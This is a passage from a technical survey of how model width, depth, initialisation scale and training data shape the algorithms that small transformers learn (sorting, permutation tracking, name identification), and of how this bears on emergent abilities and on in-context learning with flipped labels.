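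Crowding of this kind is a problem for a network whose attention spreads over nearby values. On lists of 128 numbers, an average of 8.7 numbers each received more than 4% of the attention weight in the single-stage networks, compared with 3.1 in the first layer of the two-stage networks. Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Execution Engines*, had already found that transformers trained on lists of up to eight numbers confused close values such as 53 and 54, and that their attention blurred on longer lists. The paper's basic model was less than 10% accurate on lists of 100 numbers.

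In the newer experiments, two-stage networks sorted lists of every length up to all 256 numbers almost perfectly, while single-stage networks did not. Their outputs are therefore enough to tell the two solutions apart, without removing anything from the networks. Only the two-stage networks can sort a shuffled list of 16 consecutive numbers, such as 100 to 115. The chance that the next training example is such a list is about 2 in $10^{23}$, so we can safely assume that no network ever saw one. This is a cleaner test than a longer list because the length and the numbers are familiar, and the only new feature is how close together the numbers are.

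The failure comes from the training data as well as the solution. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 wrote 89% of the numbers correctly on a fully consecutive list. If the errors were independent, about 3% of such lists would be entirely right. Those trained on lists of 64, where the mean gap is about 4, made no mistakes on consecutive lists. One attention layer can therefore handle crowded lists when training includes enough close numbers.

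However, every network handled gaps up to some size and failed abruptly beyond it, and this limit shrank as the training lists got longer. Two-stage networks trained on lists of 16 or more numbers handled the longest lists, but those trained on shorter lists varied widely in how well they did.

### What changed with width

To compare widths, Gatmiry and colleagues kept the vocabulary at 256 and the list length at 16, and classified 70 successful networks at each width. The share of two-stage networks fell from 100% at a width of 32 to zero at 80, passing 50% between 60 and 62.

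Vocabulary size had the opposite effect. With 100 seeds at each size, nearly all networks were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. The researchers attribute both results to how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity. A larger vocabulary puts more numbers into vectors of the same size, which makes neighbouring numbers harder to tell apart, and wider vectors make them easier to tell apart. On this account, a network uses the second layer when one attention layer can't easily separate neighbours.

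Gap size might also explain the vocabulary result. For lists of 16, going from 64 possible numbers to 512 also raises the mean gap from 3.8 to 30.2, and two-stage networks rely on their second layer when gaps are large. But gap size can't fully explain the result. Longer training lists shrink the gaps, yet when the researchers varied list length with the vocabulary fixed, the two-stage share did not consistently rise or fall.

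They propose a more specific mechanism for width. To sort with one attention layer, a network must give every number a score that ranks it correctly against its neighbours. A wider network can place the numbers along a larger set of nearly perpendicular directions, so it may be able to produce this ranking with smaller weights. Because training starts from small weights, it would reach such a solution sooner.

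The width results are consistent with this hypothesis, but also with any other account in which width favours the single-stage solution. If the hypothesis is right, the attention weights of single-stage networks should be clearly smaller at width 80 than at width 60, but the researchers report no comparison of weight sizes across widths.

The researchers also do not report how well the networks in the width comparison sort longer lists, having classified them only by ablation. The evidence linking the single-stage solution to failure on longer lists comes mainly from networks 64 wide, where both solutions occur. The link probably holds at a width of 80 too, but if wider vectors make neighbouring numbers easier to separate, as proposed, a wide single-stage network might handle crowded lists better than a narrow one. Giving the existing networks consecutive numbers to sort would test this without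 any new training.

### Starting scale as a rival explanation

Gatmiry and colleagues mention no adjustment of the learning rate or starting scale to the width, and their other experiments show that the starting scale alone can decide the outcome. They began with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the weights in both layers and a vocabulary of 128, then raised it slightly in one layer at a time. Each condition had 100 seeds:

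| Starting scale, layer 1 | Starting scale, layer 2 | Two-stage share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |

A likely reason is that a layer with larger starting weights produces larger gradients and so develops structure sooner. If this is the first layer, the network may solve the task before the second contributes. Networks steered towards the two-stage solution usually also handled longer lists, though a few did worse when the second layer's scale was too high.

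This result shows how delicate the choice between solutions is, but widening a network is a different intervention because it leaves the ratio between the layers unchanged. Runs in which the researchers changed the starting scale of both layers together are a closer comparison. At very large scales, nearly every network was single-stage. At intermediate scales, the preferred solution switched back and forth. At very small scales, each solution appeared about half the time according to the paper's text, but according to the plot's caption, nearly all networks outside a narrow range were single-stage.

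A fixed starting scale has a stronger effect in a wider network. With starting weights of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a single head of width $d$, each entry of the two vectors that attention compares has a typical size of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Their dot product, after the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$, is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,(\sigma\sqrt{d})^2}{\sqrt{d}} = \sigma^2 d.$$

Going from a width of 32 to 80 therefore multiplies the starting attention scores by 2.5. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.0158 at a width of 32 would do the same. Large starting scales lead to the single-stage solution, so keeping $\sigma$ fixed as width grows could account for part of the width effect. It is hard to guess how much, because the results at intermediate scales are irregular. The starting scores are tiny at both widths (0.003 and 0.008), so any effect would have to develop during training.

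The scale of the initial weights also determines which solution a model learns in other tasks. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a number followed by two symbols, each standing for an operation. Symbol 3 meant subtracting 2 and symbol 4 meant subtracting 8. The training data included most pairs of symbols with their correct results, but it showed the pair (3, 4) as subtracting 6 instead of 10 and left out the pair (4, 3).

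Given 50 and the pair (4, 3), a network that applies each operation in turn outputs 40, while one that treats the two orders as equivalent outputs 44. Networks with small starting weights tended to output 40, and those with larger starting weights tended to output 44. With still larger starting weights, deep networks failed even on pairs seen in training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with small starting weights learns the four operations because that is simpler, whereas larger starting weights let it memorize results for the ten unordered pairs.

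They write the starting standard deviation of the weights as $1/d^{\gamma}$, where $d$ is the width. A fixed value of 0.01 corresponds to $\gamma = 1.33$ at a width of 32 and $\gamma = 1.05$ at 80, so by their measure the wider sorting networks began with relatively larger weights.

### A second head and more layers

Single-stage networks do poorly on longer lists only when they have one head. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained two-layer networks of width 64 with two heads per layer, and all of them sorted longer lists even though all were single-stage. The researchers had chosen settings that would make every network single-stage, so this result doesn't show how the number of heads affects which solution a network learns. At a width of 48, most two-head networks used both layers. Two-head networks handled longer lists at every width and starting scale the researchers tried, whichever solution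 they had learned.

One-layer networks also failed on longer lists when they had one head and succeeded when they had two, so a second layer isn't necessary for sorting long lists.

Networks often left a second layer unused, but they rarely left a second head unused. The researchers trained 20 one-layer networks of width 128 with two heads, each large enough to sort alone. Removing one head eliminated most of the accuracy in all 20. Dispensable heads became more common only when networks had four or eight heads per layer.

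How two heads solve the problem is unknown. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) found in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* that heads in a one-layer sorting network can divide the range of numbers between them. If the two-head networks here did the same, each head would have to rank only part of the vocabulary, which might make neighbouring numbers easier to separate.

Language models, including some of the Pythia models, often gain heads as they get wider. A family that went from one head to two as it widened might switch to the single-stage solution without losing the ability to sort long lists. In the sorting comparison, the single head grew with the network, so the experiment can't separate the effects of network width and head size.

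Extra layers seem to have the opposite effect from extra width. The researchers trained 50 four-layer networks with a width of 64, a vocabulary of 128 and a starting scale of 0.01 in every layer. To sort, each network needed its first two, first three or all four attention layers. None could sort with just the first, whereas 74% of two-layer networks with the same vocabulary and starting scale could.

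The four-layer runs also used a slightly lower learning rate and a third as many steps, so depth was not the only difference. Still, if four-layer networks had the same single-stage share as the two-layer ones, it would be practically impossible for 50 runs to produce no single-stage networks. Widening these networks made them less likely to use a spare layer, and deepening them probably made them more likely to use at least one. We therefore can't predict which solution a larger sorting network will learn without knowing whether it is wider or deeper.

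Starting scale also mattered in the deeper networks. When the researchers halved it in the last three layers, 14 of 50 networks sorted using only the first attention layer. Those 14 failed on longer lists, while the networks that used more layers succeeded. The neat division between small and large gaps did not appear in the four-layer networks, and the researchers did not work out what the solutions that use more layers do instead.

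### When the simpler solution generalizes better

Gatmiry and colleagues used the same two-layer architecture for two related tasks. In one, the network had to write only the smallest of 16 numbers, drawn from 1 to 4,096 with repeats allowed. Some networks again used one attention layer and others used both, but this time those that used one did better on longer lists.

The two solutions fail on different inputs. Two-stage networks get worse when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists get longer. Single-stage networks handle these lists better but have more trouble with duplicates. Attention turns scores into weights by taking exponentials, so if the minimum has a score of $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the next number has a score of $a_2$, the minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only when

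$$a_1 - a_2 > \log n.$$

With 20 copies, it needs a lead of about 3. The researchers hypothesize that a second layer helps produce such leads.

The other task was to give change by always using the largest coin that fits. With coins of 25, 10 and 3 and a target of 38, the network should write 13, 3 and 0, the amounts left after each coin. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better, here with larger sets of coins. But their reliance varied more continuously than in sorting and predicted their performance less well.

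For both tasks, the researchers picked a starting scale at which the two solutions were about equally common, so the shares don't show which one training would normally favour. They did not report a comparison of widths. If width favoured the single-stage solution in minimum-finding as it does in sorting, wider networks should do better on longer lists.

### A rerun with adjusted settings

Repeating the width comparison under μP, the rules for adjusting settings to width, would help separate width from the training recipe. A sensible reference point is a width of 60, where both solutions are common and the share can move either way. If the original settings stay in place there, the rules in *Tensor Programs V* give these values at the two ends:

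| Setting | Width 32 | Width 60 | Width 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden and output weights | 0.056 | 0.030 | 0.0225 |
| Starting scale, hidden weights | 0.0137 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| Starting scale, output weights | 0.0188 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 |

The rerun would also need the μP scaling of attention scores. If the two-stage share still fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero, width would matter beyond its effect on the starting scale and the strength of each step. If the share stayed near one half at every width, the original effect would have come mostly from the fixed recipe. A slower decline would suggest that both contribute.

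The share could still change with width under μP, since widths from 32 to 80 are all narrow by the standards of Vyas and colleagues. They also found that differences between seeds shrink as networks get wider. The rerun is worth extending well beyond 80 to see whether the runs still reach the same solution as each other and whether that solution changes with width.

One reference scale would not be enough, because small changes in the starting scale can reverse which solution the networks learn. The researchers could repeat the comparison at several scales and test every network on consecutive numbers and longer lists. This would show whether width changes the solution, and whether the wider networks really sort long lists less well.

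## Experiments in which size made little difference

Li, Guo and Andreas found that models trained to track permutations learned one of two solutions, and that model size had little visible effect on which one. In a sorting task, by contrast, widening the network from 32 to 80 dimensions switched the solution it learned.

### Two ways to track a permutation

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. The model reads a series of permutations and has to give the order of the objects after each one. Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million series of 100 permutations and used 90% of them for training. One version of the task has three objects, which have six possible orders, and another has five, which have 120.

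Any permutation can be built up from swaps of two objects. Its parity is odd or even according to the number of swaps. Moving the first of three objects to the end takes two swaps, so it is even. The parity of a whole series depends only on how many of its actions are odd:

| Action | Parity of the action | Order after it | Parity so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | ABC | Even |
| 1. Swap the first two | Odd | BAC | Odd |
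| 2. Swap the last two | Odd | BCA | Even |
| 3. Move the first to the end | Even | CAB | Even |
| 4. Swap the first two | Odd | ACB | Odd |

The associative method combines neighbouring actions, as in the walker task:

1. Actions 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end. Actions 3 and 4 together swap the first and last objects.
2. Applying the first result to ABC gives BCA, and applying the second to BCA gives ACB.

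With one round of combining per layer, a series of 100 again takes seven layers.

The parity-first method, which Li, Guo and Andreas call the parity-associative algorithm, splits the answer into two parts:

1. Count the odd actions. Here there are three, so the final order must be one of the three odd ones: BAC, ACB or CBA.
2. Find out which of the three it is by combining actions in pairs.

The first step, like counting the ones in a string, needs only a few early layers, however long the series is. The second step is less well understood. In models trained on three objects, the internal activity grouped the six possible orders into three pairs, each with one odd and one even order, but the pairings differed from run to run. With five objects, knowing the parity still leaves 60 possible orders, and the researchers could describe only part of how one model represented them.

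### Telling the methods apart

The two methods' outputs differ only when they fail. Li, Guo and Andreas therefore tested each model on series of different lengths and found the length at which its accuracy dropped below 98%, both for the full order and for its parity alone. In associative models, the two lengths are the same. Parity-first models still get the parity right at lengths where they already get the full order wrong.

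The errors should also differ. A three-object model that has kept only the parity will guess the order correctly one time in three. One that has lost all information about the order will be right one time in six, and will get the parity right half the time.

A later paper, *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), reports a single-seed pilot that compared a run trained from scratch with one that started from a pretrained model. In the run from scratch, accuracy on the full answer first fell below 98% at position 9, and accuracy on parity at position 91. In the pretrained run, both first fell below 98% at position 8, and parity was then correct only 53% of the time.

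Li, Guo and Andreas also examined the models' internals by changing the first action in a series, running the model on the altered series, and restoring some of the internal activity from the original. In parity-first models, restoring activity at the earlier positions in the middle layers brought back part of the original answer but with the wrong parity, evidently because the final position already contained the parity of the altered series. These models also had attention heads that favoured odd actions. The strongest head did so at 90% of the lengths tested with three objects and 84% with five, compared with 3% and 6% in associative models.

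One kind of model therefore computes parity separately and relies on it as an intermediate result, which is good evidence for two algorithms. The researchers caution that such signs are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model follows it exactly. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports results on permutations of five objects which suggest that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each length of series. If so, a single label per model would be too coarse. However, models in that paper only have to give the final result, and having to answer after every action may encourage a model to use one method throughout.

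### What decided the method

The experiments covered several sizes of Pythia and of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Some models had been pretrained on text and others started from random weights, with up to 12 different orderings of the training data. Li, Guo and Andreas classified the runs as parity-first or associative by their errors after 10,000 steps, because the two types separate early. Parity-first models learn the parity of the entire series before they learn the orders, while associative models improve on both together.

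| Architecture | Pretrained on text | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Split about evenly | Split about evenly |
| Pythia | Mostly associative | Mostly parity-first |

The two architectures differ in several ways, including how they encode token positions and whether attention and the MLP run in sequence or in parallel. The experiments don't show which difference matters.

A short period of different training beforehand could override these tendencies. Models first trained to predict only parity went on to learn the parity-first method, even pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise favoured the associative method. Models trained from scratch on artificial documents in which some permutations tended to occur together always learned the associative method afterwards. Documents of random permutations had no effect. Models that learned the associative method generally converged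 faster and worked on longer series.

Li, Guo and Andreas report that model size had a minimal effect. They break down results by size only for the three-object task, in a chart. They don't state how many runs they did at each size, only that they used up to 12 data orders.

Twelve runs per model size would be enough to detect a reversal as complete as the one in sorting, but not a moderate shift. If 6 of 12 runs at one size learn the associative method, the 95% Wilson interval for the method's share of runs is 25% to 75%.

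The pretrained runs also provide less evidence about size than their number suggests, because runs that start from the same released model share everything that model learned from text. They can't be used to measure how much the outcome would vary if someone repeated the pretraining.

The result therefore rules out a large, consistent effect of size in the range tested, but it does not show that each method is equally common at every size tested. It is still more informative than most null results, because GPT-2 models learned both methods, so size could have affected which one a model learned.

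### When the training data change

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, asked whether a change in training data affects small and large models in the same way. They trained language models with about 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten data sets, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and Markdown files, with one model for each combination of size and data set. They then measured each model's loss on six test sets.

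Training data that gave a small model a low loss on a test set usually did the same for the largest model. On four of the six test sets, the correlation between small and large models' losses was high even for the smallest models, which used 370 times less computation than the largest. The correlation was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. On some multiple-choice tests, the losses were correlated even though the small models did no better than chance at choosing answers.

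Training differed between these models because each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gave the large models far more text. The paper also gives two sizes for the small model in its main comparison, 57 million parameters in the main text and 80 million in an appendix.

The finding is evidence against the worry that data which help a small model will often harm a large one. But it is little evidence about which algorithms the models learn, because a model trained on Markdown files will predict ordinary web pages badly whatever method it uses. Correlation also ignores how high the losses are and how much they change with the data. If three data sets give a small model losses of 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0 and a large one 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2, the correlation is perfect, but the two models could still make their predictions in quite different ways.

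Khaddaj and colleagues came closer to testing whether networks of different sizes use the same method. They estimated how much each training image affected an image classifier's outputs, using networks of many widths. A network that relies on similar stored examples should depend on different images from one that applies a general rule. Estimates from networks a thousand times smaller than the largest ImageNet classifier predicted how the large classifier's outputs would change with the training data almost as well as estimates from the large classifier itself, with rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.21. Both correlations are low, partly because the estimation method is imprecise and training is random, so the networks could differ a good deal in ways this measure misses.

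### Shared low-dimensional cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, compared the internals of trained models. A core is a small set of directions in a layer's activity that is enough for a task on its own and whose removal ruins performance. The search for one starts from the product

$$HJ^{\top} = U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

Each row of $H$ is the layer's activity on one input minus the average, and $J$ records how the task's outputs respond to small changes in that activity. The right-hand side splits the product into components and ranks them by strength. A direction ranks highly only if activity along it varies between inputs and also affects the output. Schiffman tests the model with only the top few directions, then with only those removed.

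Only some of the comparisons involve different sizes. Three networks trained on a Markov chain were the same size but had different seeds, as did three trained on modular addition. The Markov networks are evidence of agreement between seeds, because their three-dimensional cores carried nearly the same information even though their weights were almost unrelated. The mean correlation between the cores was about 0.99 after alignment.

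When the addition networks continued training with weight decay, their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, although the number needed to do the task stayed about the same. The extra dimensions repeated the same computation at more frequencies. If a large model has a bigger core than a small one, it may likewise be using the same method with more redundancy.

The comparison used six pretrained language models: three sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 774 million parameters, and larger models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. In each model, a single direction in the later layers controlled the choice. In one model, reversing this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

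Positions along this direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between the GPT-2 models, and at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. Only the GPT-2 comparison holds the architecture and training procedure roughly fixed. It shows that GPT-2 models of three sizes represent the subject's number in a similar form shortly before choosing the verb, but not how they work out that number. One model could identify the subject by grammar and another could take the first noun, and both would get "singular" on a sentence like the one above.

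The other task, indirect object identification, has more than one step. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Schiffman found one core at the repeated name and another at the last word, and fitted a linear map from the first to the second. When the core at the repeated name was altered, a map taken from a different model and translated into this model's coordinates predicted 60% of the change in the core at the last word, compared with 77% for the model's own map. This is better evidence of a shared procedure, because it concerns how one intermediate result leads to the next. But the 60% is an average over models that differ in architecture and training data as well as size.

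### Older comparisons of circuits, widths and losses

The same task was the main test in an earlier study of a single family. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, worked out how the Pythia model with 160 million parameters finds the right name:

1. Some attention heads detect that a name has been repeated.
2. Other heads use this to direct attention away from the repeated name.
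3. A last group copies the remaining name to the output, while another lowers the score of the repeated one.

They then measured how much each step mattered in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They disabled each step's heads and compared the effect with that of disabling everything that could have played the same part. The heads in the last step accounted for more than 70% of the effect, and those in the other steps generally accounted for more than half. One type of head that detects repetition was missing from the smallest of these models but present in the others. Larger models also tended to use more components.

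Individual heads could change while the steps of the algorithm stayed the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at 30 billion, when other heads took over.

This is direct evidence that one procedure recurs across a family, so larger models don't abandon the small model's method on every task. But Tigges and colleagues looked for a single known algorithm, and their scores don't rule out that other mechanisms also contribute. They also chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

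Results are less uniform when only width varies. The wide μP networks that Vyas and colleagues trained agreed in their losses and features, but narrower ones did worse. To remove the noise that comes from random seeds, they averaged the outputs of many narrow networks with different seeds. The averages did better than single narrow networks but worse than one wide network, and the gap was larger on harder tasks. Narrowness therefore changes the learned function systematically rather than only adding noise, at least below the width where results settle down. Vyas and colleagues did not test whether the change amounts to a different algorithm.

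*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared saved versions of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It matched them by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, instead of comparing them at the end of training. At the same perplexity, models of different sizes made similar predictions and had similar accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks. Small and large models apparently learn much the same things in the same order, though the models also differed in batch size and number of training steps.

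Xia and colleagues found an exception in text they generated, which the 125-million-parameter model gave a much higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The text was mostly grammatical but implausible, such as "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great". Early in training, the probability of such text rose in all the models. It kept rising in the smallest model until the end of training but began to fall in the larger ones. So a large model can pass through a stage where a small one stays.

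### Where the null results differ from the positive ones

The experiments with and without an effect of size differ in more than their outcomes:

| Task | What grew | Was the smallest model near its limit? | Were both solutions within reach? | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Width | Perhaps, since some of the narrowest networks lost the ability to sort | Yes, at intermediate widths | Reversal |
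| Regression in context | Depth or width | Yes, small models had higher error | Unclear for the shallowest models | Nearest rule changed |
| Question formation | Depth | Not on familiar sentences | Yes at six layers, rarely observed at three | More runs followed a named rule |
| Permutation tracking | Width and depth together | No sign of it | Yes, in GPT-2 | None visible |
| Finding the right name | Width and depth together | Yes, the 70-million-parameter model failed | No second solution known | Same main steps |

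The sorting and permutation-tracking experiments differ most obviously in model capacity. A two-layer sorting network that is 32 dimensions wide has to fit 256 numbers into its vectors. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters has 12 layers and needs only seven to combine 100 actions in pairs. If size affects which algorithm a model learns mainly when one of them is hard to fit, the permutation models may all have been too large to show the effect.

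The name-finding result is harder to compare, because no one has identified a competing solution that a larger model might have learned instead. If there is only one good method, it is less surprising that models of different sizes learn it.

It also matters whether a model grows wider or deeper. In sorting, extra width and extra depth seemed to have opposite effects. Larger GPT-2 and Pythia models are mostly both wider and deeper, so two such effects could partly cancel. The permutation experiments did not separate the effects of width and depth.

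Shallower models would be a better test. If each layer at most doubles the number of actions combined, four layers can combine only 16, which is too few for either method at a length of 100. Three objects can also be tracked with a fixed number of layers at any length, by counting the rotations modulo 3, forwards or backwards depending on the parity of the swaps before them. Li, Guo and Andreas found no model that worked like this. If networks with three or four layers learned this method and deeper ones of the same width did not, permutation tracking would be another task in which size changes the solution.

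## What such evidence says about scale and emergent capability

A large model that suddenly succeeds at a task smaller ones failed may have learned a new algorithm, since the sorting networks show that size can change which algorithm is learned. But researchers still disagree about what causes such jumps and whether they are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their suddenness as contested.

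### Four accounts of sudden improvement

Wei and colleagues hold that some abilities appear only beyond a certain scale, though they say there are few compelling explanations for this. One possibility they suggest is that a problem with many sequential steps may need a model with a similar number of layers. Another is that a larger model can store more facts. If depth is the cause, the large model may use a method that the small one has too few layers to carry out. But both models could look up answers in the same way, with the large one finding more of them, if the cause is memory. Wei and colleagues also stress that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, because better training data may lower it.

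Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens and counts as right only if every token is right. If a model with $N$ parameters gets each token right with probability $p$, and the loss per token falls smoothly with size, then

$$p = e^{-(c/N)^{a}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx p^{\,n},$$

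where $c$ and $a$ are positive constants. With $c$ = 400 million, $a = 0.5$ and five-digit answers, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Chance that one digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 1 billion | 53% | 4% | 2.3 |
| 10 billion | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 100 billion | 94% | 73% | 0.3 |

The share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply, even though the model's accuracy on individual digits improves throughout. A small test set makes the climb look even sharper, because an accuracy of 0.005% will almost always show up as zero.

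Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict score but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. (This concentration is only telling if the two measures cover a much smaller share of the tasks overall, since common measures will produce many of the jumps whatever the cause.)

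The choice of score doesn't explain every case. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and objected that it doesn't account for why the quality of a model's intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024) still found jumps on two multiple-choice tests when they scored models by the probability each assigned to the right answer.

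Zhao and colleagues argue that jumps can be real for individual models while the chance of success changes gradually. Their evidence comes mostly from counting, addition and question formation, but they also tested Qwen2.5 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Training such models from scratch many times would cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output weights to random values, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

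When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs with 0.5 billion parameters split into two clusters. One cluster scored near 0% because the models didn't produce valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All the runs with 1.5 billion parameters scored around that level or above it. The two clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. However, they trained the smaller model for two passes through the data and the larger one for five, so the models differed in more than size. The clusters also differed in whether the models had learned the answer format, rather than in how well they knew the subjects.

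Huang and colleagues attribute the new abilities that appear with scale to differences in how models learn rare tasks. In a small model, training on common tasks keeps erasing progress on rare ones, while a large model retains enough of that progress to build on. They say this complements explanations based on what a model can represent or how efficiently it uses data.

The four accounts have different consequences for algorithms, and each suggests a different test:

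| Source of the jump | Algorithms of small and large models | A test |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold of scale | May differ, especially if the small model lacks depth | Try to find the ability in a small model by any kind of training |
| The choice of score | Can be the same, with fewer errors in the large model | Score the same outputs continuously |
| A changing chance of success | Vary between runs of one size, in proportions that change with size | Train many seeds at each size |
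| Less interference | The small model lacks the rare task's solution but could hold it | Make the task more common in training |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same jump. For example, interference could determine how likely a run is to learn a task, and an all-or-nothing score could then exaggerate the result.

### Jumps without new algorithms, and new algorithms without jumps

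A jump in score can coincide with a new algorithm. Huang and colleagues inserted a task into ordinary text that required models to add hidden numbers modulo 100. A model that only memorized the training pairs would get about 1% of the test pairs right by guessing, while one that placed the numbers on circles and added the angles could get nearly all of them right. Only the larger models that saw the task often enough generalized after fitting the training pairs. The larger models also contained more of the circular features needed to add numbers as angles. If the smaller models were relying on memory, which Huang and colleagues did not establish, both the algorithm and the score changed with size.

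The algorithm can also change while the score stays the same. The sorting networks learned different solutions at widths of 32 and 80, but sorted ordinary lists perfectly at both. A benchmark would reveal the change only if it included inputs that the two solutions handle differently, such as lists of consecutive numbers, on which the wider networks' accuracy would probably collapse.

A score can jump even if the algorithm stays the same. If every model in the table of five-digit answers added by carrying from column to column, and the larger ones just made fewer mistakes, the share of perfect answers would still rise from almost nothing to 73%. This is only a possibility, because Schaeffer and colleagues did not identify how GPT-3 adds.

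An unchanged algorithm can produce a jump in performance that survives any reasonable choice of score. Suppose every model in a family tracks the order of three objects by combining neighbouring actions in pairs, with one round per layer. Six layers can combine 64 actions. On a series of 100 random actions, the model's final answer ignores the first 36, which leaves all six orders equally likely, so it is right 17% of the time. A seventh layer extends the range to 128 actions, and accuracy rises to 100%. The loss falls from $\log 6$, about 1.8, to zero, so the jump also appears under a continuous measure. A very strict definition might count the extra round as a new algorithm, but it would then have to count every added layer as one too.

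Finally, both the algorithm and the ability may stay the same as models grow. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters use the same main steps to pick out the right name in a sentence. All of these models can do the task, so no new ability appears in that range.

A change of algorithm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an emergent capability. A smooth performance curve doesn't rule out a change of algorithm, because the share of runs that learn each algorithm can shift gradually with model size. To attribute a jump in performance to a new algorithm, researchers need to test models on both sides of the jump with diagnostic inputs or examine their internals.

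### Flipped labels in pretrained models

The best-known attempt to do this with pretrained language models uses misleading examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models a prompt of labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new item to label. A model could succeed either by relying on what the words "positive" and "negative" mean or by learning from the examples which label goes with which kind of review. With ordinary labels, both methods give the same answer.

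To test whether a model relies on meaning or follows the examples, the researchers flipped the labels in the prompt, so that good reviews were marked negative and bad ones positive. They left the correct answers for the test items unchanged. A model that relies on meaning should keep its usual accuracy, while one that follows the examples should fall well below 50%. The experiment used six tasks with two labels each, 16 examples per label and 100 test items per task.

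When all the labels were flipped, the smaller models' accuracy fell only a little and often stayed above chance. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The lowest score among Google's PaLM models was 31%.

Scores like these don't show that a model always follows the examples. Suppose text-davinci-002 went by the examples on a fraction $f$ of the items and by meaning on the rest, and was equally accurate either way. Then

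$$0.903\,(1-f) + 0.097f = 0.225,$$

which gives $f = 0.84$. Since the score is an average over six tasks, the model could also have followed the examples completely on most tasks and hardly at all on another.

A second experiment suggests that small models can learn somewhat from the examples. Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", so the labels' meanings could not help. Small models lost more accuracy than large ones but still beat chance on several tasks. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters stayed around chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model did far better. Small models seem to learn from examples when the task is easy and the labels carry no misleading meaning. Scale therefore seems to change the balance between following the labels' meanings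 and following the examples, more than it adds a rule that small models lack entirely.

The models also differed in more than size. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so Jerry Wei and colleagues had to assume their order by size. They also could not tell whether the InstructGPT models started from the same base models as GPT-3. Because the GPT-3 models fell to the level of guessing but not below it, the researchers classed all of them as "small", including the one with about 175 billion parameters, which makes the claim about size partly circular.

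The PaLM models give a fairer comparison because they shared training data and procedure and differed only in size. But there was only one model of each size, so the comparison doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The Flan-PaLM models are PaLM models trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. None of them scored below guessing, so instruction training was enough to remove the behaviour that size had apparently produced in the 540-billion-parameter model.

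### Does the theory explain the flip?

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on two simplified models. One is a single linear attention layer that performs regression in context and can use at most $r$ input directions. They prove that the best small model keeps the $r$ directions in which the inputs vary most and gives them the same weights as the full model does. A larger model keeps those directions and adds less important ones.

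If only the first $r$ directions matter for the answer, the extra ones bring in noise. For a prompt with $M$ examples, going from $r$ to $r'$ directions raises the expected squared error by approximately

$$\frac{r' - r}{M}\,(S + \sigma^2),$$

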